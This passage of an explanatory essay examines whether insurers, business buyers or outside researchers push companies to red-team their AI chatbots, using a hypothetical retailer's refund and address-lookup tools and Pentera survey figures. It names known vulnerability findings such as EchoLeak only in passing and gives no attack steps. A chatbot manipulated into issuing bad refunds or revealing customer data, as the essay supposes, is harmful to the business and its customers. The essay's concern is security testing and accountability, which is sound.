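If that answer is accurate, insurers could be the main reason that large American companies test AI. In the same survey, 52% of the executives said that their penetration testers target AI systems. If every company with an insurance requirement met it through such a test, those companies would make up about 85% of the ones that test, and only 8% of all the companies surveyed would be testing AI without an insurer requiring it. But Pentera hasn't published how the two answers overlap, so many companies with a requirement may not have met it, or some executives may have misunderstood one of the questions.

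It seems quite likely that some executives misunderstood the question. An insurer might ask for the company's annual penetration test report, and an executive whose chatbot runs on the same network might count that as proof about AI. The question also had no answer option for companies without cyber insurance. Insurers' application forms would be better evidence, because they would show whether insurers mention AI by name and whether they accept an ordinary penetration test.

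Answers to another of Pentera's questions suggest that insurers also push companies towards products. Insurers had compelled about 48% of the executives to install at least one security product they hadn't been considering. Another 58% said their insurer had recommended products without insisting, though the two groups overlap a little, and only one executive in 300 said the insurer had never raised the subject. Pentera sells a product that insurers might recommend. Even so, it makes sense for an insurer to prefer products, because a purchase is easier to verify than the quality of a red-team report.

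An insurer also cares about only some of the retailer's risks. A cyber policy usually has an excess, the amount the policyholder pays towards each loss before the insurer pays anything, and a £40 refund will be far below it. The insurer has more reason to worry about a chatbot that reveals thousands of addresses. A test designed to satisfy an insurer might therefore check the lookup tool thoroughly and leave out the refund tool, even though the retailer would pay for every bad refund itself.

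### Do customers ask?

The retailer's shoppers won't ask whether anyone has tested the chatbot by attacking it, and couldn't judge the answer if they did. They might leave after a well-publicised leak, but that pressure comes too late to prevent the first leak.

Companies that buy AI products for their own use have more influence, since they can send vendors a questionnaire before signing a contract. It is hard to establish how many ask about adversarial testing. Many businesses in the British government's survey worried little about security when they bought from established companies, so many buyers, at least among small firms, probably ask very little.

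A buyer who asks a vague question such as "Do you test your AI for security?" may learn only that a penetration test took place, as with HubSpot's agents. Buyers would learn more by asking for the latest test record and a description of what has changed in the product since then, which a supplier that has done the work can provide in an afternoon.

Large customers could make such questions routine. If a supermarket chain refused to buy a support chatbot without a recent test record, the supplier would have to produce one, and could also show it to smaller customers who wouldn't have thought to ask. The chain would still have to test the chatbot with its own refund rules and order database.

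For now, outside researchers seem to push suppliers at least as effectively as customers do. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak after Aim Security found it. The developer of the most popular chatbot plugin fixed a flaw that allowed forged messages after Kaya and colleagues reported it, although the plugin's customers could have asked for a fix at any time.
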